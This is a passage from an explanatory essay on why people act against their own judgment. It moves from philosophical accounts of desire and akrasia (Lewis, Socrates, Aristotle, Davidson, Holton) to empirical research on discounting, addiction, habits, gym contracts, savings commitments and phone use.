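Piller argues in *Doing What Is Best* that the argument must contain a mistake, because it would prove too much. It doesn't depend on what "good" means, so if it works, a rational egoist need not want what she believes is best for herself, and a follower of decision theory need not want the option she believes has the highest expected utility. Anyone who deliberates carefully, reaches the right conclusion and wants to act on it has a desire that matches a belief, and it would be strange if rationality forbade this. This is a reason to look for a mistake, but it doesn't show where the mistake is.

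*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* traces the flaw in Lewis's argument to Invariance. Lewis used Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which usually treats desirability as news value, meaning how glad a person would be to learn that something is true. Anything she already knows has a news value of zero. Suppose she thinks the meeting has a 0.5 probability of being cancelled, and gives its cancellation a news value of 4 and its going ahead a news value of −4. If the probability of cancellation rises to 0.8, its news value falls to 1.6, and when she is certain of it, its news value is zero. News value therefore changes with probability, which Invariance rules out. Jeffrey noted that Socrates says something similar in Plato's *Symposium*, that people desire only what they do not yet have. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) also concludes that the argument is unsound, because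 principles Lewis himself accepted show that one of its essential assumptions is false.

The objection to Invariance is persuasive if desire is a kind of hope. It is less persuasive for valuing, because the sleeper still values her health after she learns that she is healthy. Suppose each complete way the world might be has a fixed score for how good it would be, and the desirability of A is the probability-weighted average score of the possibilities in which A is true. Learning A doesn't change the relative probabilities of those possibilities, so A's desirability stays the same, as Invariance requires.

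Rejecting Invariance doesn't save the original equation either. On Jeffrey's scale, everything a person knows to be true has the same desirability, so the equation would require her to be equally confident that each of these things is good. If she learned that a meeting had been cancelled and a pipe had burst, she would have to be as confident that the burst pipe was good as that the cancellation was. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* also gives a counterexample that rules out every version of the thesis that recognises only two levels of goodness.

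Others think the equation was a poor statement of the view from the start. *Absolute value as belief* (2010) follows Ruth Weintraub in arguing that no sensible opponent of Hume would accept it. One problem is that it does not distinguish how good something is from how likely it is to be good. Piller contrasts being sure that a phone works half the time with thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly. Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. If a free evening is equally likely to have a goodness of 2 or 10, she should desire it to degree 6. Broome holds that this is consistent with decision theory and that both followers and opponents of Hume should accept it.

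The belief could also be conditional. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, report that Lewis split his opponents' thesis into two claims, that V(A) = P(Å | A) and that A and Å are independent. He argues against the second. Someone who kept only the first would desire the cancellation to the degree that she thinks it good, supposing it has happened. For the sleeper, that degree is 1/2 both before and after her colleague's remark, so the remark creates no conflict.

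Hájek and Pettit propose that the meaning of "good" depends on the person's state of mind. Lewis's argument assumes that Å is the same proposition throughout. But if "cancelling is good" means something like "cancelling would serve my concerns, given what I now believe", then the colleague's remark changes which proposition the sentence expresses. The old proposition now has a probability of 2/3, but her desire no longer has to match it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* similarly finds that both Broome's thesis and a version of desire-as-belief with many levels of goodness are consistent with decision theory, provided the content of propositions about value can shift.

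Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition each time a person's beliefs change, we can nearly always find one whose probability equals the strength of her desire, but we have no reason to think that proposition is about what is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of ethics already make goodness or rightness depend on the agent's state of mind, so the choice need not be arbitrary. Someone who thinks the sleeper's good depends partly on her own concerns and beliefs can accept this reply more easily than someone who thinks her judgment that rest is good is about a fact that doesn't depend on her at all.

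Watson's theory is less exposed to the argument than the equation is. He claims that judging something good brings some desire for it, but not that the strength of the desire must equal the probability of the judgment. In his second kind of divergence, a person's desires are out of proportion to her values, and this can happen at midnight without her having changed her mind about anything.

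## How can people knowingly act against their own judgment?

Watson's theory allows the sleeper to keep watching while she judges that she should stop, but it doesn't explain how anyone does this. If she chose the more expensive of two holidays, nobody would be puzzled, because price is only one consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) contrasts that kind of choice with that of a man who is convinced that one option is better *all things considered* and freely takes the other. He has already weighed everything in favour of the option he takes and found that it wasn't enough, so it is hard to see what is left to explain why he takes it.

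### Overcome by pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates says most people think passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag a person's knowledge about like a slave. They say that someone who does what he knows to be bad has been "overcome by pleasure". Socrates thinks this explanation is absurd.

Socrates begins by asking why people call some pleasures bad. They object to the disease and poverty that come later, which are painful or keep people from other pleasures, and not to the enjoyment itself. So by their own account "good" amounts to "pleasant" and "bad" to "painful", and Socrates may swap the words. The popular explanation then becomes that a man does something bad, knowing it is bad, because something good overcame him. This good must have been too small to be worth the bad, or the man would have made no mistake. He has therefore knowingly accepted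 a greater evil in return for a lesser good, and Socrates holds that nobody does that willingly.

Socrates thinks people who seem to act against their judgment have measured wrongly. Pleasures and pains, like objects, look larger when they are near. Suppose watching another video at midnight would give someone 2 units of pleasure now and 5 units of pain tomorrow. Socrates would deny that she knowingly accepts the greater pain, because when she chooses, it looks like only 1 unit and watching seems worthwhile. She lacks an "art of measurement", and Plato has Socrates conclude that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree".

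Swapping the words works only if people care about nothing but pleasure and pain. If the sleeper wants an early night partly out of duty to her colleague, she is not trading a larger amount of one thing for a smaller amount of the same thing. Even for someone who cares only about pleasure, the argument shows that knowingly making a bad trade would be foolish, not that it never happens. The comparison with eyesight can also be used against the argument. A distant tower still looks small to someone who has measured it and knows its height. Likewise, the sleeper might know exactly how bad tomorrow will be and hardly be moved by it.

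### Having knowledge without using it

Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that Socrates' view that the akratic person acts in ignorance "plainly contradicts the observed facts". Before temptation arrives, the akratic person does not think he ought to give in. This distinguishes him from the self-indulgent person, who thinks he should always pursue the pleasure in front of him. It doesn't help to say that the akratic person has only an opinion about what is best, since some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know. If he does act in ignorance, Aristotle wants to know what kind of ignorance it is.

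His answer is that people can know something without using the knowledge. It would be strange for someone to act against knowledge he was using, but not against knowledge he merely had. A general rule also guides action only when the person applies it to the case at hand. A man may know that dry food is good for everyone without having in mind that this food is dry. The sleeper may know that after eleven she shouldn't start anything long, while actively thinking that funny videos are pleasant and that this one is funny. Those thoughts don't contradict her rule, but once they are active, appetite moves her to watch.

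But she may also say aloud at midnight that she ought to stop. Aristotle thinks that saying so doesn't prove she knows it. In his view, anger and sexual appetite alter the body and leave people in a condition like being asleep, mad or drunk. A drunk can recite Empedocles' verses, and a beginner can string together the phrases of a science he doesn't yet understand. Aristotle compares what akratic people say to actors' lines. He admits that this brings back much of Socrates' position, because passion overpowers only the person's grasp of the particular case, not knowledge of the general rule.

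This describes some late nights well, especially those on which people lose track of time. It is less convincing when the person is calm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which J. L. Austin imagines himself at a college dinner where the dessert is divided into one segment per diner. He takes two, without snatching or wolfing them down, and remarks that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

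In 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a conclusion like Socrates' with a different argument. He thought the function of an "ought" judgment is to guide conduct, which it can do only by answering the question "What shall I do?" The answer has to be a command to oneself, "Let me do it", and nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if he can. So anyone who fails to act either was unable to or did not really make the judgment. Perhaps he meant only that other people would say he ought to act. Both things happen, but Hare needs one or the other to be true in every case, and Austin at dinner seems neither helpless nor insincere. Hare's view also implies that an observer can infer people's judgments from their actions, much as Samuelson hoped to infer their preferences.

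Hare feared that if judging an option best had no special connection with action, choosing a different option would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another.

### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson tried to keep the connection and also allow for akrasia, in a paper of 1970. He found three principles plausible:

- If a person judges that it would be better to do A than B, she wants to do A more than B.
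- If she wants to do A more than B, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do A if she does either of them intentionally.
- People sometimes do B intentionally while believing that they could do A and judging that, all things considered, A would be better.

At midnight the sleeper judges it better to turn off the light than to watch another video. By Davidson's principles, she therefore wants to turn off the light more than she wants to watch the video. Since she believes she is free to do either, she will turn off the light if she intentionally does one of them. Yet she intentionally watches the video, so Davidson seems to have to give up one of the principles.

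Davidson keeps all three by taking the words "all things considered" literally. When people weigh up reasons, they judge that, in light of some consideration *r*, A is better than B. The sleeper can judge that turning off the light is better in light of tomorrow's tiredness and that the video is better in light of the fun she would have. These judgments don't contradict each other because neither is an unconditional verdict on which option is better. She can then pool everything she thinks relevant into one set, *e*, and judge that turning off the light is better in light of *e*. Davidson argues that this judgment is still relative to *e*, so it does not logically imply the unconditional judgment "A is better than B". The encyclopedia entry compares her to Hercule Poirot, who can think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it.

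The three principles are consistent because the principle about wanting concerns unconditional judgments, while the akratic person's judgment in favour of A is only relative to her reasons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain how such a person comes to act against that judgment, using the example of someone who eats a cake. Relative to all her reasons, she judges it best not to eat it. But she forms an unconditional judgment in favour of eating it based on the taste alone, leaving out her health, and acts on that judgment.

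She has not contradicted herself, but Davidson thinks she is irrational. She violates what he calls the *principle of continence*, that people should perform the action they judge best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. She has a reason to eat the cake but, in her own view, no reason to eat it *rather than* leave it, so she cannot make full sense of what she does.

Bratman tested this in 1979 with the example of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next morning. A friend asks how he can have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Unlike Poirot, he seems to have reached an unconditional judgment and acted against it, which Davidson's principles rule out.

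A defender of Davidson could say that Sam's drinking shows he never reached the verdict. But if the drinking is the only evidence, the defender is inferring Sam's judgment from his action, as Hare did. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum reports that many philosophers deny that weak-willed people judge unconditionally in favour of what they do. He also reports that Bratman and David Pears think people can act against their unconditional judgment. If people can do this, at least one of Davidson's first two principles is false.

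### Seeing the good and not wanting it

The principle that people want one thing more than another if they judge it better is the easier of the two to doubt, because of the tired and despairing people Stocker describes. In the passage Smith quotes in his symposium with Lewis and Johnston, Stocker adds that these people need not think there is any less good to be had. Part of their misery may be that they see all this good and lack the will or the strength to pursue it.

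People in these cases need not be tempted by anything else. A man in despair may see that ringing a friend would do him good, yet stay in his chair even though staying there doesn't appeal to him at all. If he isn't choosing to stay, he may not even count as akratic on Davidson's definition, which covers only intentional actions. His case is still a counterexample to the principle about wanting. Stocker concludes that whether people are moved by what they judge good depends on their mood, energy and interest.

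Smith replies that people whose despair or apathy cuts their desires off from their judgments are to that extent irrational. Stocker had already considered this reply and rejected it because despair and apathy are not always signs of irrationality. Smith grants that a person can despair without being irrational, but thinks despair would never separate a perfectly rational person's desires from his judgments. He adds that the same conditions interfere with other kinds of reasoning. An exhausted man may accept two premises and fail to draw the obvious conclusion, and people blame the exhaustion without doubting that the conclusion follows.

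The parallel is persuasive as long as "irrational" means only that a judgment and a desire don't match as they should. The word would be harsh as a criticism of the man in the chair.

Smith's reply also suggests a way to repair Davidson's principles. He argues only that a rational person has *some* desire for what she judges good, but someone could go further and hold that if a *rational* person judges one option better than another, she wants it more. Sam's case then involves no contradiction. He judges abstaining better but wants the wine more and drinks it, so he is not fully rational. This keeps a connection between judgment and action, which Hare feared losing, but as a standard people can fail to meet.

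### Weakness and compulsion

If the desire for another video can be much stronger than the sleeper's judgment warrants, perhaps she could not help acting on it. Most people would distinguish weakness from compulsion by saying that only the weak person could have resisted. Watson argued in 1977 that this way of distinguishing them is unjustified.

It is hard to explain why someone who could have resisted did not. If the sleeper decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, she seems to have changed her mind about what was best, and so no longer acted against her judgment. If she underestimated how much effort it would take, she made a mistake about the facts, which is not what people usually mean by weakness. The remaining possibility is that she tried as hard as she could and failed, but then she seems to have been compelled.

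Watson distinguished weakness from compulsion by comparing people with a normal standard of self-control. A weak person gives in because she has not developed the normal capacities, while a compelled person faces a desire that she could not have resisted even with them. Since most adults can learn to put down a phone, someone who stays up on hers is weak, whereas Frankfurt's unwilling addict is compelled. It seems to follow that she may have been no more able to stop at midnight than he was, and that she can be blamed only for not developing the capacity. Whether she is weak also seems to depend on other people, because she would count as compelled if nobody could put down a phone.

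Others have tried to defend the ordinary view. Smith, in *Rational Capacities*, starts by distinguishing failure to exercise a capacity from lack of it, but agrees with Watson that an unexercised capacity is harder to make sense of than it looks. Evidence that someone had a capacity she didn't use would presumably have to come from other occasions. If the sleeper puts the phone down whenever her sister rings, as she did on several nights last week, she probably had the capacity to do so tonight. *Weakness and compulsion* defends the common-sense view that compulsion excuses people to the extent that they cannot choose what they do.

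*What is the difference between weakness of will and compulsion* discusses another proposal, which distinguishes the two by whether the agent identifies with the desire that moves her. This avoids the question of what she could have done, but a simple version would be too lenient, because the sleeper might completely disown her taste for late videos and still have been able to turn them off.

### Broken resolutions

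Richard Holton thinks philosophers have been wrong to equate weakness of will with akrasia. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he argues that weakness of will is a failure to keep a *resolution*, an intention formed partly to defeat inclinations the person expects to have later. Someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because she fancies another is merely fickle. But if the sleeper resolves at half past ten to ignore the pull of the videos and gives in to it at eleven, she is weak-willed.

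Akrasia and weakness of will can occur separately. Holton describes a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to and never will. He is akratic whenever he eats a steak, but he has no resolution to break. Conversely, a man might resolve on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because he expects to feel lazy then. On Tuesday he does, and persuades himself that a run wouldn't be best after all. He is weak-willed but not akratic, since he no longer judges that he should run.

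Alison McIntyre points out that if akrasia were always the worse fault, the runner could make himself less at fault by talking himself out of his judgment. She thinks he would usually do better to stay clear-headed and admit that he is failing. This seems right, because a runner who still thinks he should have gone has a reason to try again on Wednesday.

Breaking a resolution is not always weakness of will. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, would be stubborn to persist once the thirst became terrible. Holton therefore counts only *unreasonable* revisions of a resolution as weakness of will, so an observer must decide what it was reasonable to do before calling someone weak-willed.

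Holton first presented his view as an account of what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". He and Joshua May later ran experiments and concluded, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, that neither his earlier account nor that of his critic Alfred Mele was quite right. They suggest that several factors affect whether people apply the phrase, and that it has no strict definition. Beebe (2013), in *Weakness of will, reasonability, and compulsion*, likewise reports that ordinary people do not think of weakness of will solely as akrasia.

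Whatever the phrase means, Socrates' puzzle remains, because calling the meat-eater strong-willed or shameless doesn't explain how he can judge one thing best and freely do another. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) argues, following Aristotle, that akrasia is the more basic failure, and that a broken resolution is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it.

Holton's account raises the question of how people keep resolutions, which the older debate neglected. A smoker may want to quit soon, yet whenever someone offers him a cigarette, he may prefer to smoke that one. If people always do what they most want, he needs some way to connect refusing a single cigarette with quitting. He might come to believe that he will quit for good if he refuses this one and never quit if he accepts it. That belief is hard to sustain, since many people quit only after several attempts.

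Holton also objects that this explanation attributes keeping a resolution to a stronger desire, when it usually feels like an effort *against* one. He proposes that willpower is a separate faculty that can hold people to a resolution despite strong contrary desires. If so, people do not always do what they most want, and Davidson's second principle is false as well. Holton cites evidence that people's pulse and blood pressure rise when they regulate their emotions or attention against their inclinations. This is evidence of effort but not of a separate faculty, because choosing between two tempting dishes can also take effort. Holton admits this, and relies on the claim that the two experiences differ. A diner may regret the dish she passed over, but she is unlikely to feel the shame or guilt that can follow a broken resolution.

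## What causes the gap between intention and action, and how large is it?

Holton's smoker wants to quit soon, yet prefers to smoke each cigarette that someone offers him. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains choices like his by the way people value rewards at different delays. Value falls with delay, and it falls most steeply just before the reward is due. A cigarette can therefore look better than health when it is within reach, even if health looks better when both are a long way off. Ainslie (2009), in *Pleasure and Aversion*, describes the fall with a hyperbola:

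V = A / (1 + kD)

A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can have either a reward worth 50 on day 10 or one worth 100 on day 13. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger one 100/14, or about 7.1, so she plans to wait. By day 10 the smaller reward is worth 50, while the larger one is still three days away and worth only 25. Her preference flips on day 8, when both are worth about 16.7.

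Economists traditionally used an exponential curve, V = Aδ^D, in which each day of delay multiplies the value by the same fraction δ. The table compares the two curves, with δ = 0.9.

| Day of choice | 50 on day 10 (hyperbolic) | 100 on day 13 (hyperbolic) | 50 on day 10 (exponential) | 100 on day 13 (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 59.0 |
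| 10 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 72.9 |

On the exponential curve, the larger reward is always worth 2δ³ times as much as the smaller one, because the rewards are three days apart. If δ is 0.9, that ratio is 1.46, so she always prefers to wait. If δ is 0.7, it is 0.69, so she always prefers the smaller reward. An exponential discounter can be very impatient, but she never changes her mind just because time has passed.

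Ainslie reports that hyperbolas fit the choices of both people and animals better than exponential curves do. People and animals both switch to the smaller reward as it gets close. Animals sometimes choose, in advance, an option that keeps the smaller reward from becoming available, much as the sleeper did when she paid to block her videos.

People and animals also choose larger, later rewards more often when they have to make a whole series of choices at once. The hyperbola explains this too. On day 9 of the example, the smaller reward is worth 25 and the larger one 20, so she would take the smaller. If the same choice will recur three more times, at ten-day intervals, and she must now choose the same way for all four, the smaller rewards add up to 33.0 and the larger ones to 33.5, so she waits. This may be why it helps a smoker to think of his choice about one cigarette as settling whether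 he will quit, if he can believe it.

A reversal can be reasonable. If her car breaks down on day 9, she may have a good reason to take the 50. Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* therefore defines impulsiveness as temporarily preferring an option that is poorer by one's usual standards, without any new information about its value. This definition is useful for identifying when someone acts against her own standards, though it assumes that her usual standards are the ones that count.

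### Only today is special

Most economists use a simpler formula, which Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014) credit David Laibson with first applying to individual choice, in 1997. It values a stream of costs and benefits as

V = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is what happens today, u₁ what happens tomorrow, and so on. The fraction δ discounts each day of delay, as before, while β reduces everything after today by the same proportion. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. If β is less than 1, the person has *present bias*, which means she gives extra weight to immediate rewards and costs and reverses her plans when the time comes to act.

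Suppose β is 0.7 and there is no other discounting, so δ is 1. A task costs 6 units of effort on the day and pays 8 the day after. For the sleeper, it might be turning off the light, which costs her some fun tonight and makes tomorrow better. The day before, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, and the task is worth

0.7 × 8 − 0.7 × 6 = 1.4.

On the day itself, only the benefit lies in the future, and the task is worth

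0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4.

So she plans to do the task and then doesn't. If she can put it off, it looks worth 1.4 again tomorrow, and she can go on planning it every day without ever doing it.

A sophisticated planner knows this about herself and may want a *commitment device*, an arrangement that makes it harder to abandon her plan or penalizes her for doing so. Here a fine of 0.5, payable on the spot if she skips the task, would be enough to make her do it, so she would never pay the fine. But suppose she is only partly aware of the problem and believes her β is 0.73. She then expects to fall short by 0.16 and might settle for a fine of 0.2. On the day she is short by 0.4, so she skips the task and also pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than if she had made no commitment.

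Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* applied this reasoning to savings. An asset that takes time to sell can protect its owner from her own impatience, because she has to start the sale one period before she receives the money. Laibson suggested that financial innovation may have lowered American savings rates by making assets easier to sell.

Ainslie's curve and Laibson's formula differ on when people switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one. In Laibson's formula, β reduces two future rewards by the same proportion, so no one switches until the smaller one is available immediately. On Ainslie's curve, people can switch days earlier. Ainslie cites an experiment in which people switched even though the smaller reward was never immediate, which favours his curve. He thinks economists prefer Laibson's formula largely because it keeps their calculations manageable.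 Either can account for most of the behaviour described below.

### Wanting without liking

Discounting can explain why someone would choose videos over rest at eleven, but it doesn't explain why Sarah stayed up for reruns she didn't like. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that the brain processes that make people pursue a reward differ from those that make them enjoy it. They use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts. This pull doesn't require thinking that the thing would be good to have, or even consciously desiring it.

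Neuroscientists used to think that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this in the 1980s with rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human infants do. As Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily. But these rats still reacted normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, and they could learn to dislike a taste they had liked. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more keenly but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

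A rat's facial expressions are indirect evidence of pleasure, so results from people, who can describe what they feel, are important. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and some patients become apathetic about food and other rewards, yet they rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes much as other people do. Drugs that suppress dopamine also reduce how much people say they want rewards without reducing how much they like them.

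In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and often insisted that they had sampled them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The dose was too low to produce any feelings they could report or any detectable change in heart rate or blood pressure. People can apparently pursue something without enjoying it or knowing they prefer it. Someone watching the users' choices would have known more about their preferences than they did, but wouldn't have learned whether they were glad to have those preferences.

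Robinson and Berridge apply the distinction to addiction. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to drugs and to reminders of them. "Wanting" then grows even if the pleasure from the drug stays the same or declines, and it can persist for months or years after the person stops. The reaction depends heavily on context. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until landing approaches. Heck (2026) likewise describes responses to cues that become automatic, rigid and at odds with a person's broader goals.

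Most people who use drugs don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% do. They offer their theory to explain compulsion, not every indulgence. A milder version of the same process may have kept Sarah watching, but she could also have been bored or avoiding the thought of tomorrow.

Ainslie doubts that "wanting" is a separate process. He suggests that rewards can produce preferences lasting anything from a fraction of a second to years, and that an urge to do something unpleasant is a very brief preference. One surgeon with Tourette's syndrome stops having tics while he operates, which shows that a strong enough incentive can overcome such urges. Urges do compete with other motives, but Ainslie can explain the cocaine users only by defining a reward as whatever makes a person tend to repeat what led to it. That definition doesn't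 require pleasure, so he seems to concede much of what Robinson and Berridge claim.

Disliking what one pursues is also different from not endorsing it. Someone can dislike every minute of physiotherapy and still fully endorse doing it. People with addictions who sincerely want to quit have a more serious problem, because they keep being drawn to something they neither enjoy much nor want for themselves.

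### Habit and inattention

Many failures to act on an intention involve no inner conflict. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had always lit a cigarette after eating, so finishing the apple had triggered the habit while his attention was on the conversation. He hadn't reconsidered his reasons for not smoking, and presumably endorsed them throughout.

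Robinson and Berridge, who retell the story, prefer this older idea of a habit as an automatic response that takes over when attention lapses. Many modern researchers instead count an action as habitual if it continues after its reward has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge object that a powerful craving could produce the same persistence. They also doubt that habit can explain addiction by itself, because people often need ingenuity to find money and a dealer and make a new plan each day. Habit seems to explain why the sleeper picks up her phone when she gets into bed better than it explains why she goes looking for the old tablet.

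People also fail to act on their intentions because they forget them. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an experiment in which 8% of healthy young adults forgot what they intended to do after only five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. It also describes an "ostrich problem", in which people avoid checking their bank balances or tracking what they eat, partly to keep thinking well of themselves. People who avoid checking may suspect what they would find, so their inattention isn't entirely innocent.

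Experience can strengthen or weaken the link between intention and action. Doing something a few times makes an intention more stable and easier to act on. After many repetitions, the behaviour becomes automatic, and intentions predict it less well. For example, a person who has put her phone on the bedside table for years may benefit more from moving the charger than from resolving more firmly to keep the phone elsewhere.

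### How much of an intention becomes action

Intentions and later behaviour have an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in what people do. But this doesn't show how much people's behaviour would change if their intentions changed. For example, someone who has always exercised will probably both intend to exercise and do so, whether or not the intention makes much difference.

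Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour. McDermott (2016) contrasts this result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which found a weaker effect on behaviour. Even 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions, since a treatment can also change behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do something.

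Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and don't, whom Sheeran calls "inclined abstainers", and much less from people who act without intending to. Not all inclined abstainers fail by their own standards. Some fall ill, lack money or find the task harder than they expected, and others change their minds beforehand. Sheeran and Webb report that the best predictor of whether someone will act on an intention is how stable it is over time, which suggests that part of the gap comes from people who had dropped their intention before the time came to act, perhaps for good reasons.

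### Paying for a gym and not going

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England gyms for about three years. Those who paid the full price for a monthly contract, over $70, went 4.36 times a month in their first six months. They paid about $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Eighty percent would have saved money by paying per visit. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187.

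Such members could have bought the contract as a commitment device, since each extra visit is free once they have paid the monthly fee. But people who understood their present bias would also have cancelled sooner. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that if such a person would save a dollar a day by cancelling, the average delay would be under 15 days even with a β of 0.5. A naive member with a β of 0.7, who keeps expecting to cancel tomorrow, would delay by more than 60 days, which matches the records. Forgetting to cancel could explain the delay but not the choice of contract. Pressure from sales staff could explain much of both.

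People also seem to forecast their own behavior badly. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym users in a California shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month. They expected 9.5 visits on average, compared with an average of 4.17 in the clubs' records. The comparison is indirect because the records covered different people. When asked to suppose they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 said they would choose the ten-visit pass.

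The records are good evidence that members expected to go to the gym more than they did, but weaker evidence that they acted against their own judgment. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that overconfidence about how efficiently one will get things done could alone predict the same pattern. A member who expected to have free evenings but had none may think she was right to stay at work.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, came closer to separating these explanations in a study of 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They compared how often members expected to go over four weeks with how often they went, and estimated how often members *wanted* to go. If someone expects to make eight visits and would receive a small payment for each, raising the payment by a dollar should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay more than that for the raise,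 she must value the extra push to exercise. On average, members valued the push at $1.78 for each additional visit. They overestimated how often they would go, but they also knew that they would go less than they wanted to.

Carrera and colleagues estimated that people had an average β of 0.55 but behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. The estimated long-run benefit of a visit was $9.66. Viewed in advance, a visit is worth making if the effort is equivalent to losing less than that. When the time comes, the benefit feels like 0.55 × $9.66, or $5.31, so people skip any visit whose effort outweighs that amount. But they expect the benefit to feel like 0.84 × $9.66, or $8.11. If the effort is equivalent to losing $7, they expect to go but don't. If it is equivalent to losing $9, they wish they would go but already know they won't. On these estimates, people don't foresee most of the gap between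 what they want to do and what they will do.

The same study undermines a popular measure of the gap. Members could choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times. The conditional payment can never earn them more money, so economists often take choosing it to show that a person knows she has a self-control problem. For a target of 12 visits, 49% chose it. But 27–34% of members also chose contracts that would pay them only if they went less often than some target, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Many of them must have misjudged the contracts or accepted whatever they were offered. When the researchers told people about their past attendance and warned them that members usually overestimate it, fewer wanted the contracts that required going more.

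These contracts can still change behaviour. People randomly given the 12-visit contract made 3.51 more visits on average. In *Put a Bet on It*, Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues (2023) randomised 1,629 members of a Stockholm gym to compare contracts with and without money at stake, and found that offering members a contract with money at stake raised their monthly visits. But neither result shows that the people who sign up are the ones who need the help. The five pounds the sleeper spent on blocking software is therefore weaker evidence of what she wants than it first seemed.

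### Savings and phones

In the best-known field test of commitment, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a bank in the Philippines. A month later, they offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that restricted access to their own savings, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. As present bias would predict, women were more likely to accept if their answers to hypothetical questions about money showed more patience over future trade-offs than over immediate ones. Carrera and colleagues point out that the pattern didn't hold for men, or for women when the questions were about rice or ice cream.

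The share of clients with a self-control problem could be higher or lower than the 28% who accepted. Some who refused may have had a problem without knowing it, and some who accepted may have had other reasons for putting money out of reach, such as keeping it from relatives who might ask for it.

Another Philippine experiment shows that people can lose money by choosing a commitment badly. In *When Commitment Fails*, John offered low-income people a savings plan with regular instalments and let them choose their own penalty for missing payments. Among 913 participants, those offered the plan saved much more on average, but 55% of clients who took it up defaulted and lost money. John suggests that the penalties may have been too low to make them keep paying, as with the person who thought a fine of 0.2 would be enough. Unexpected expenses could also lead someone to default, in which case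 the problem would be her circumstances or her forecast of them. But bad luck alone would have to be very common to explain why more than half the clients defaulted.

Phone use gives a more direct measure, because people can restrict it without giving up money. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment conducted with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Some were temporarily paid to use social media less, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that habit plays a part. Others could limit their own future screen time, which also reduced use substantially. People who set limits without being paid probably do want to use their phones less, though some may have set them because the researchers suggested it.

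The participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. Someone like this may correctly weigh the enjoyment of watching videos tonight against being tired tomorrow, but forget that watching tonight will make videos harder to resist tomorrow night.

Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief on the same experiment, attributes about one-third of social media use to digital addiction. The researchers calculated that share with a model of habit and self-control rather than observing it directly, and it could be different now that both the apps and their users have changed. The estimate also implies that people would keep about two-thirds of their use even without digital addiction. A recommendation feed that counts only minutes can't distinguish this use from the addictive third.

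## Should endorsed desires outrank the desires people act on?

The estimate that a third of people's social media use is addictive depends on comparing their actual use with what it would be if they had no self-control problems. This standard favors what a woman wants when she sets a screen limit in the morning over what she wants when she scrolls past it at night. Most people would probably side with her morning self too, but the conflict alone doesn't show which of her desires should count for more.

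### One smoker, three answers

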